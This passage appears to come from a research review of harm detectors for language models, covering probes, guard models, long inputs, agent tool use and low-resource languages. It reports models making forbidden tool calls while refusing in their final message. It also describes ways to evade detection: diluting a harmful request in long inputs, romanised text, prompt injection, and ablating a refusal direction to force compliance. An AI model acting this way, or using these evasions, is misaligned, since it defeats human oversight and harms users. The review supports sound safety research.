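| Source of test traces | Harmful traces caught, strict | Harmful traces caught, loose | Harmless traces flagged, strict | Harmless traces flagged, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
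| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

At the strict setting, ICP missed 27.3% of harmful deployment traces, about 3.5 times the rate for campaign traces. It also raised more false alarms on deployment traces, so changing the threshold alone would not close the gap. The Gray Swan figures are less certain because that part of the test set is small. The 19.3% figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

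These deployment traces came from the same source as some of the training data, so 72.7% may be too high an estimate for a new product or a new group of users. Alfano and colleagues say transfer to other deployed systems is an open question.

### Changes inside the campaign were a poor guide

Alfano and colleagues also tested shifts they could create within the campaign, and most made little difference. On traces whose tools really ran, a probe trained on simulated tools scored 0.892 and one trained on real tools scored 0.903, with a 95% interval for the difference that included zero. On adversarial requests, a probe trained only on direct requests scored 0.910 and one trained on adversarial requests scored 0.917.

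The largest loss came from training on off-policy data, meaning traces in which a different model wrote the answers and took the actions. Beam can process such a trace to produce hidden states for the probe, but the other model may phrase its answers or plan its actions differently, so these hidden states may differ from those in Beam's own sessions. On Beam's traces, a probe trained on traces from DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897 (80% average recall), while one trained on Beam's traces scored 0.926 (86%). On DeepSeek's traces, there was no loss from using the other model's data. The probe trained on Beam's traces scored 0.926, and the one trained on DeepSeek's scored 0.919.

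Off-policy data therefore seems to be a modest problem here, and simulated tools a smaller one. Switching from campaign-only to mixed training made nearly five times as much difference on the deployment and vendor traces as the largest of these changes did. All variations of the campaign apparently shared a weakness, which Alfano and colleagues don't identify. It could be the objectives, which came mostly from catalogues of techniques, or the way the simulated users pursued them. Comparing missed deployment traces with the most similar campaign traces would be one way to find out.

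### Real text with automatic labels

The deployment traces come from actual use, but an automated process labelled them, not people who had investigated what happened. As in the BarrierSteer experiments, the training and test labels came from a single process, so recall here is the share of examples labelled harmful by that process that ICP also flags.

Suppose the labelling process recognises a share *j* of the harmful traces and makes no false accusations. If the detector catches a share *r* of the traces labelled harmful and a share *q* of the harmful ones labelled harmless, its true recall is

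*jr* + (1 − *j*)*q*.

With *j* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.93, the true recall could be from 84% to 94%, depending on *q*. The test cannot measure *q* because it counts those traces as harmless.

Some evidence suggests that *q* is above zero for individual passages. At the loose setting, ICP flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless within harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless traces. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling process had missed. This suggests that ICP raises fewer false alarms than the published figures indicate. But they read only passages that ICP had flagged, so they couldn't find harm that both ICP and the labelling process had missed.

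Using the same labeller for training and test data also affects comparisons between detectors. At the loose setting, the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful passages and ICP caught 93.1%, though Kimi K3 also flagged fewer harmless ones. Kimi K3 had only a written policy, while ICP was trained on about a million verdicts from the process that labelled the test. Some of ICP's lead may come from learning how that process handles borderline cases.

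McKenzie and colleagues had the same problem, since GPT-4o labelled both their synthetic training data and their test data. They had people label part of the test data as a check. The people agreed well with GPT-4o, in some cases better than they agreed with one another. This makes it less likely that the probes learned only GPT-4o's quirks. But "high-stakes" is a broad concept, and people may find it harder to agree on the boundary between a permitted and a forbidden security test.

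### Tests with other sources of labels

Alfano and colleagues also tested ICP on three outside datasets without changing the thresholds. One, SWE-chat, contains coding sessions by real users. At the loose setting, ICP flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions, compared with 6.9% of the harmless deployment traces. The validation traces used to set the threshold included deliberately difficult harmless cases, so a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms on those traces can produce far fewer on ordinary programming.

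CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, consists of isolated requests. The test used 1,000 harmful requests about techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that had also guided the synthetic campaign, and 750 harmless security questions for comparison. The benchmark's design determined which requests counted as harmful. ICP caught 67.6% of the harmful requests at the strict setting and 78.7% at the loose one, compared with 94.7% at the loose setting in the main test set.

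ICP also lost its lead over the language-model classifiers on CyberSecEval, where its partial AUROC was 0.867 and theirs ranged from 0.877 to 0.893. Some of its lead on the earlier test may have come from sharing a labeller with that test. The unfamiliar format could also explain the loss, because ICP had learned mostly from long sessions.

The third dataset contained attacks on Beam by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, whose own judge decided which attacks succeeded. Of 15,507 attempts at 88 harmful behaviours, 1,282 succeeded, a rate of 8.27%. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks through ICP. At the loose setting, it flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. Blocking these would have left 87 successful attacks, a rate of 0.56%.

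Those 87 misses involved 16 of the 88 behaviours, so for 18% of the behaviours at least one recorded attack would have succeeded without raising an alarm. Without monitoring, at least one attack succeeded for 77 of the 88. Gray Swan had also supplied some of ICP's training traces, so Shade's methods may have partly overlapped with those in the training data. Shade received no feedback from ICP, and an attacker who could see which attempts raised an alarm might find more ways past it.

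## Do detectors keep working on long inputs and when the model acts as an agent?

Most labelled safety data come from short chats, where the harm is in the request or the answer, although Reflection AI trained its cyber probe on whole agent sessions. On very long inputs, some probes trained on short prompts missed nearly every attack, mainly because of how they combined the scores of individual tokens. Agents can also do harm in ways that chat labels don't cover.

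### How Google DeepMind tested its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes monitor only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using hidden states from the layer halfway through the model. The published training mixture has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

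The tests used five kinds of attack. Security experts had collected the short attacks. The long attacks placed a harmful request before, after or inside a huge collection of code. The team excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that start with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious. The known jailbreaks applied published tricks to short attacks. For automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, and a rewrite counted only if the answer to it was still harmful.

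The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed. The last column shows false alarms on long harmless inputs. The last row is for a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
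| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

### Why averaging hides an attack

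A probe that scores every token must combine the scores, a step called pooling. The linear probe averages them. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9997, compared with −1 if the request were absent. The measured results fit this explanation. The linear probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless inputs, so it barely distinguished between them.

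An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. Token *j* receives the weight

exp(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is a learned relevance score. If the 50 harmful tokens have a relevance 5 higher than the rest, they receive 99% of the weight in the 100-token prompt but only 0.8% in the 900,000-token one. They would need a lead of almost 10 to receive half the weight in the long prompt. Short training prompts give the probe little reason to learn such a large lead, because 5 is already enough for them.

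In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe trained on short inputs missed 87.9% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless inputs. Their text describes the opposite problem, that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. They chose the probe's threshold on short prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught some of the missed attacks.

Training on long inputs reduced the miss rate to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The hidden states of prompts with up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training program has to keep moving them in and out.

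Using the highest token scores instead of an average prevents the dilution, but a few wrongly high scores can then trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. When the team applied this rule to a probe trained with ordinary attention, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. Using the rule during training as well cut those false alarms to 7.8%.

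The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages as its score. Text outside a window cannot dilute that window's average, and one odd token has less influence than under the maximum rule. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, even though its training data contained no long examples.

The attention probe failed on long inputs because it lost the necessary information when it combined the scores. Missing labels or uninformative hidden states don't explain the failure, since the rolling-window probe found most of the attacks using the same layer and only short training examples. A detector's design can therefore leave a region uncovered even when the data are good enough.

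### What better pooling did not fix

The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29%. In these conversations the intent emerges over several messages, so the rolling probe's ten-token window contains enough evidence only if its hidden states reflect the earlier turns. The 41 multi-turn training examples may also have been too few.

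The maximum rule's low miss rates on multi-turn attacks and automated red teaming are less impressive because it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the rolling-window probe and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All the detectors with acceptable false-alarm rates did poorly against red teaming. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, about five times its miss rate for short attacks. The attacks were simple. The team had first tried giving the attacking model feedback over several rounds, but this worked no better than having it start afresh each time.

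Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe classified the clear cases, and Flash classified the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores. Another arrangement sent fewer prompts to Flash and still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini. The study did not test whether the probes can detect harm partway through an agent's session.

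### How agents can do harm

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can do harm through its actions as well as through what it writes. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. A detector that judges each message separately would find nothing harmful in the request or the payment.

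Attackers can exploit this without sending the model a harmful request. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads while working for an innocent user. Whether sending a file is safe may then depend on whether the user or the attacker asked for it.

Harm can also build up over several steps. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on compressing the records of long agent sessions, notes that evidence of harm is often spread across instructions, tool outputs, plans and actions. But most guardrails in production check one tool call at a time, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). *AgentTrust* also reports that a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code is 100,000 tokens or more, which is long enough for poor pooling to hide a harmful step.

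Sometimes the model's own conduct causes the harm. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected the test environment to the internet. If the model ignores signs that its surroundings are real, it may break into a stranger's system. A detector of malicious requests would not help, because the testers have no harmful intent.

### Models that refuse in chat and act with tools

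Refusal training also relies largely on chat examples. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether it carries over to tool use. They wrote three matched versions of each request, one for ordinary chat and two for a model with tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or lacked a required approval. The rules rarely flagged harmless runs with tools (1.4% to 3.4%).

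The table covers 384 harmful requests per model. The last two columns give the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | Same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
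| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command-R's figure is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the difference from chat may come partly from the wording.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause in the hidden states. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless chat prompts from the average for harmful ones. A new state's position along this direction serves as a score, as in a simple linear probe. Harmful requests scored lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, so a threshold set on chat prompts would miss more of them. In the fifth, Llama, the average score barely changed, but a direction computed from prompts with tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the chat direction (1 would mean identical).

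A low score on the chat direction still predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 depending on the model. But restoring the score to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost always by stopping the tool call. Of the calls that the models still made after this correction, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Steering along this direction would therefore mostly change whether the model acts and do little to make its actions safer.

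A model can even refuse a request and take a forbidden action in the same session. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. In most of the six domains tested, any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data counted as forbidden, so in some cases the model may have looked at the data first and then decided not to help.

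Such sessions are a problem for detectors trained on chat. A labeller that judges only the final message will label the session safe. A detector that has learned to distinguish refusing from complying, as BarrierSteer's barriers may have done, could make the same mistake.

### Chat guard models on agents' actions

Guard models trained on conversations can recognise a harmful request to an agent but often miss an injected one. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them on TS-Bench, a benchmark of individual tool calls introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). One part of TS-Bench is named after AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, and another after AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection.

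The table gives F1 scores for the unsafe class. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches nothing has an F1 of zero.

| Detector | Main purpose | AgentHarm part | AgentDojo part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Guarding conversations | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guarding conversations | 82.3 | 26.1 |
| ProGuard | Guarding conversations | 82.4 | 9.6 |
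| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General use | 65.9 | 72.6 |
| StepGuard | Guarding agents | 75.2 | 93.0 |

Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe calls in the AgentDojo part, but its accuracy there was still about 71% because most of the calls were safe. The general model did far better with half as many parameters, so the chat guards probably didn't fail for lack of capability. They may have learned a definition of harm that doesn't include obeying the wrong person.

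StepGuard started from that same general model. Zheng and colleagues trained it on generated sessions with identical histories up to a risky step, followed by either a safe or an unsafe action. They also included harmless uses of the same tools, so that a tool's name alone would not indicate danger. The comparison with the general model suggests that such examples can fill much of the gap.

### What the hidden states contain

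Some of the missing information may be inside the guard models. Jiao and Anderson compared 180 pairs of sessions. The sessions in each pair had identical messages and the same final action, and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one example, the safe description has fields named "username" and "password", while the unsafe one has only "u" and "p", which could lead the agent to put the password in the wrong place.

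The researchers measured how often each guard gave the unsafe session a higher score, where chance is 50%. On the tool-description pairs, three guards did no better than chance, including AgentDoG, which was trained on agent sessions. They were right more than 70% of the time on pairs that differed in openly harmful content. Scoring sessions along a direction computed from the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of the tool-description pairs correctly. In the general model Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 98%, but it fell to 54% when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never used.

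This result shows that a probe trained on such pairs can use the information, but a probe trained on something else may not. The labels are also debatable, because nobody reran the sessions to check whether the vague descriptions caused harm. A guard that treats both sessions alike may be applying a definition of "unsafe" that doesn't include badly documented tools.

The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost perpendicular, and each ranked the other kind of pair less accurately. In another test, Jiao and Anderson used one benchmark for both kinds of harm and removed the direction that separates unsafe sessions in general from safe ones. Detectors for one kind of harm then had an AUROC of only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

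Those last figures probably exaggerate the problem. Suppose *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the average hidden states of the two unsafe groups and the safe group, and the unsafe groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ sessions. The general unsafe direction, if also computed from averages, is proportional to *n*₁*d*₁ + *n*₂*d*₂. Removing it makes this sum zero, so what remains of *d*₁ and *d*₂ must point in opposite directions. A detector trained on one kind of harm should then have an AUROC below 0.5 on the other. An ordinary detector would keep the general direction and could use it.

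Jiao and Anderson ran a more realistic test by holding out whole benchmarks. They trained TACIT, a classifier that reads a general model's hidden states, on six collections of agent sessions. With examples from all six in training, its best version on Qwen3-4B had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 86.2. When they trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, the average fell to 65.7. The strongest guard model scored 61.1 on the same sessions.

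The the size of the drop varied widely between benchmarks. On R-Judge, the score fell only from 97.0 to 89.4, but on TraceSafe it fell from 86.5 to 48.3, about what random guessing would give. The benchmarks differ in their labelling policies as well as their harms, so not all of the drop comes from harms missing in training. The test also gives little evidence about very long sessions, because the classifiers processed at most 16,384 tokens and cut out the middle of anything longer.

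### Learning from the consequences of actions

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, propose learning an agent's safe set from what its actions lead to instead of from labelled text. An engineer defines a margin *ℓ*(*s*) that is negative when the world is in a failed state *s*. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The value of a situation *z*, as the agent represents it, is

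*V*(*z*) = max<sub>*π*</sub> min<sub>*t* ≥ 0</sub> *ℓ*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *π* is a way of choosing actions and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the world after *t* steps. This is the smallest margin the agent would ever reach if it did everything possible to avoid failure. The safe set contains the situations with *V*(*z*) ≥ 0. A car that hasn't hit anything is already outside this set if no steering can prevent a crash.

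Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulators to train a small language model to estimate these values and choose recovery actions. In the driving test, their system, ReGuard, reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 44% for a model trained on a language-model judge's ratings of single actions and 85% for a controller with access to the car's exact position.

In these runs, ReGuard accepted 99% of the actions from which it could still recover, but also 44% of those from which it could not. Its coverage of unsafe actions was therefore only 56%, even though its training signal came from actual outcomes in the simulator. In the shopping test, it kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting points, compared with five for the model it was built on. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training.

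Learning from consequences removes the need to label dangerous text, but the engineer still has to define failure, and the simulator has to reproduce it reliably. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators don't exist for many kinds of agent, and that their method learns a single, fixed definition of safety. Training a shopping agent only to stay within budget doesn't teach it to avoid a fraudulent seller, because the margin function omits that harm, just as a set of labels could.

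## Do detectors work in languages missing from the safety labels?

Most labelled safety examples are in English. If a model represents a harmful request in much the same way in every language, a detector trained on English examples should also work in Swahili. It could still fail if the model was trained on so little Swahili that its hidden states barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or if the harm takes a local form that no English example resembles.

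Researchers use three kinds of test, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others. Prompts translated from English test only whether the representation of familiar harms carries over to another language. Prompts written by native speakers can also include local harms. The third kind uses text that mixes languages or scripts, as many people do online. Almost all the evidence on probes comes from translated prompts. Researchers have tested guard models in all three ways, but most of the mixed text was machine-generated.

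### A small test in Indonesian

In a five-week project in early 2026, Ivan Wiryadi translated McKenzie and colleagues' evaluation sets for high-stakes probes into Indonesian and tested such probes on the translations without retraining. Average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The performance gap between synthetic training data and more natural test data was much larger, at 6% to 13%.

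This is a narrow test. Indonesian is widely written, so the models were probably trained on a lot of it, and translated conversations don't test for local harms. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data also included requests in several languages, which may have helped the probes generalize across languages.

AUROC can also hide a shift in the scores. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe requests and 3 for unsafe ones. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 1.64 catches 91% of unsafe requests while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. If every score is 1.5 lower in another language, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the same threshold catches only 44% of unsafe requests.

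### Is there a shared direction for harm?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. For each language, they computed the direction from the average hidden state on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction from a model's hidden states made it comply with about 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why removing one language's direction also worked in the others.

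However, harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English, and least clearly in Yoruba. Without any interference, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a larger Qwen model. The refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed substantially from it. Ivanova measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and between 0.05 and 0.09 for the other three.

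Adding the English direction to the hidden states still cut compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model's later layers therefore respond to this direction in both languages. For a detector to work in Bashkir, a harmful request must also move the hidden state along the direction without this intervention.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful prompts on average in ten languages with a lot of text on the web, but 44% in six languages with little text: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Scores along a single direction computed from the ten languages with a lot of text still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages.

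Harmful prompts scored lower in the six rarer languages, so a threshold set on the common languages could miss them, as in the numerical example. One or two labelled examples of each class in a new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

Aziz and colleagues also used a classifier built from the ten languages to decide when to steer a model towards refusal. The table shows each model's refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six rarer languages.

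| Model | No steering | Classifier trained on common languages | With 32 examples per class in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The classifier made results worse on Llama until it had examples in the new language, but on Qwen and Gemma most of the gain came without such examples.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

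The harmless prompts in these experiments were ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in topic and wording, so a probe could tell them apart without representing harm very precisely. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) therefore compared two datasets. One used ordinary harmless instructions, and the other used XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. For each dataset, they trained probes on the English version and tested them on machine translations into nine other languages. The table gives AUROC for seven of the ten languages, including English.

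| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, ordinary | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

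In Amharic, the probes could barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sounded similar. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the probes don't reliably score the harmful requests above the harmless ones.

Bad translations probably don't explain the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how much of the original text this recovered. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.21 for Telugu, 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese.

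This check can miss serious translation errors, because many of XSTest's harmless prompts depend on a double meaning, such as "killing" a computer process. If a translator picks the wrong sense of one word, a harmless question can become harmful with little change in the average overlap. Native speakers would have to read the translations to rule this out.

Another possible cause is that the models split words in some languages into many tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. But it uses about five in both Hindi and Amharic, and the Hindi probe lost only 0.07.

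The choice of layer may also have weakened transfer. On Qwen, the XSTest probe used layer 23 and the other probe used layer 13 because those layers worked best in English. However, the test prompts were translations of the English prompts that the probe had learned from, so results on new requests could be worse than those in the table.

The two studies are compatible. A probe trained on common languages can often tell a harmful Swahili request from an ordinary one, but it makes many more mistakes when the harmless request sounds dangerous. Nobody has yet shown whether a few dozen Swahili examples would fix that.

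### Harms written by native speakers

Developers of guard models often translate English safety data into several languages and rely on transfer to the rest. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained in 13 languages and meant for 100. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that a guard trained in nine languages works in more than 20. The test data is often translated too, so good scores don't show that a guard recognises local harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that its own multilingual data and the outside benchmark it uses, PolyGuardPrompts, both come from translated English data.

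*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests translated and local harms separately in seven Southeast Asian languages, with an English version of every prompt. The first set contains translations of English benchmarks, corrected by native speakers. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about local topics such as festivals and public figures. The third set contains requests for content that encourages people to break local taboos.

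The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector scores high if it catches most harmful prompts with few false alarms.

| Guard model | Translated: English / local languages | Native-written: English / local languages | Taboos: English / local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94 / 90 | 97 / 96 | 57 / 47 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86 / 83 | 97 / 95 | 52 / 56 |
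| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91 / 76 | 98 / 83 | 41 / 32 |

Across all the models tested, scores in the local languages averaged 5.7 points below English on the translated prompts and 6.1 points below on the native-written ones. A local setting therefore lowered scores only slightly when the harmful intent was clear. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

The taboo scores are much lower, but they exaggerate the difference because random guessing also scores lower on the taboo set. Random guessing has an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful prompts, which is 22% in the taboo set, 50% in the native-written set and 58% in the translated set. The taboo labels are also less certain, because when annotators reached no majority, the prompt was labelled "sensitive", and the test counted sensitive prompts as safe.

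Still, the guards did poorly on taboos in English too, so language can't be the main cause. The main cause may be that they haven't learned local norms. Tasawong and colleagues instructed three general models to consider the relevant country's norms. This raised the score of a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points in the local languages, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5. Instructions, and perhaps labels, may help only if the model has already learned the norms they refer to.

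*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how models respond to local harms. It combines Bangla prompts from six sources, including BanglaSafe, whose creators wrote prompts in Bangla based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Six language models responded appropriately to 54% of the BanglaSafe prompts, compared with 68% to 83% for the other sources of unsafe prompts, most of which derive from English data. However, BanglaSafe contributes only 108 prompts, and this result concerns the models' own answers, not a separate detector.

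Few studies have tested probes in languages missing from the safety labels. Aziz and colleagues report that their best Gemma classifier reached 90% balanced accuracy on IndoSafety, a benchmark of culturally grounded harms in Indonesian languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe prompts flagged and the share of safe prompts passed.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared literal and localised prompts more directly. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to fit local culture. If *r*<sub>en</sub> is the direction from safe to harmful prompts in English and *r*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the same direction in another language, the share of the English signal that remains is

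(*r*<sub>en</sub>·*r*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub>·*r*<sub>en</sub>).

For literal translations, this was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in some. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. Localising the prompts made little difference, since the literal and localised directions within each language were almost parallel. In this test, changing the language mattered far more than changing the cultural setting.

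A small share doesn't necessarily mean that a detector would fail. Checkervarty's probes transferred well between kinds of high-stakes conversation whose directions were almost perpendicular. But the probes that Oppong and colleagues trained in English often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe, although the results varied between layers.

### Mixed languages and scripts

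Many people write their language in Latin letters or mix it with English. *Script Gap* (2025) reports that 56% of messages to one Indian maternal-health organisation are romanised. Kabir and colleagues tested whether guards can handle such text using 2,049 prompts, each written in Bangla script, in romanised Bangla, and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu.

| Guard model | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, mixed | Missed, romanised | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, romanised |
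|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

Mixing languages did little to weaken detection, but romanisation nearly doubled PolyGuard's miss rates and more than doubled IndicGuard's. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more harmful prompts when they were romanised, but only because it flagged far more prompts overall. Some misses reflect different definitions of "unsafe", since the prompts labelled unsafe include insults that don't ask for dangerous help. But recall also fell on the most severe requests, from 84% in Bangla script to 56% in romanised text for PolyGuard, and from 84% to 49% for IndicGuard.

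Kabir and colleagues also trained their own small classifier on one form at a time. The version trained only on Bangla script had a macro-F1 (here over four severity levels) of 87 on that script, 76 on mixed text and 39 on romanised text. Training on all three forms raised the romanised score to 84, so labels in the missing script closed most of the gap between romanised text and Bangla script.

That version missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but this figure probably makes it look better than it is. Of the 698 harmless test prompts, 576 are product complaints that a program inserted into fixed templates, and the training data contain many more like them. The classifier may partly be detecting the templates, much as Fomin's probes could detect a dataset's format.

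The romanised and mixed-language prompts were both machine-generated. The mixed ones replace about 40% of the words with translations, sometimes ungrammatically, so text that people mix themselves could be easier or harder to classify. *Going PLACES* (2026) used mixed-language prompts that people wrote for image generators. In 2.13% of all the prompts, harmful or not, a filter flagged the English translation but not the original, so the miss rate among harmful prompts could be much higher.

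The evidence on probes is even weaker. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.61 for English-trained probes tested on mixed-language requests involving ten languages. Retraining on all ten languages didn't help on average. But the probes were also near chance on the English items, and Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels, so the failure may have little to do with mixing languages.

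## Do detectors recognise new kinds of harm and new jailbreak styles?

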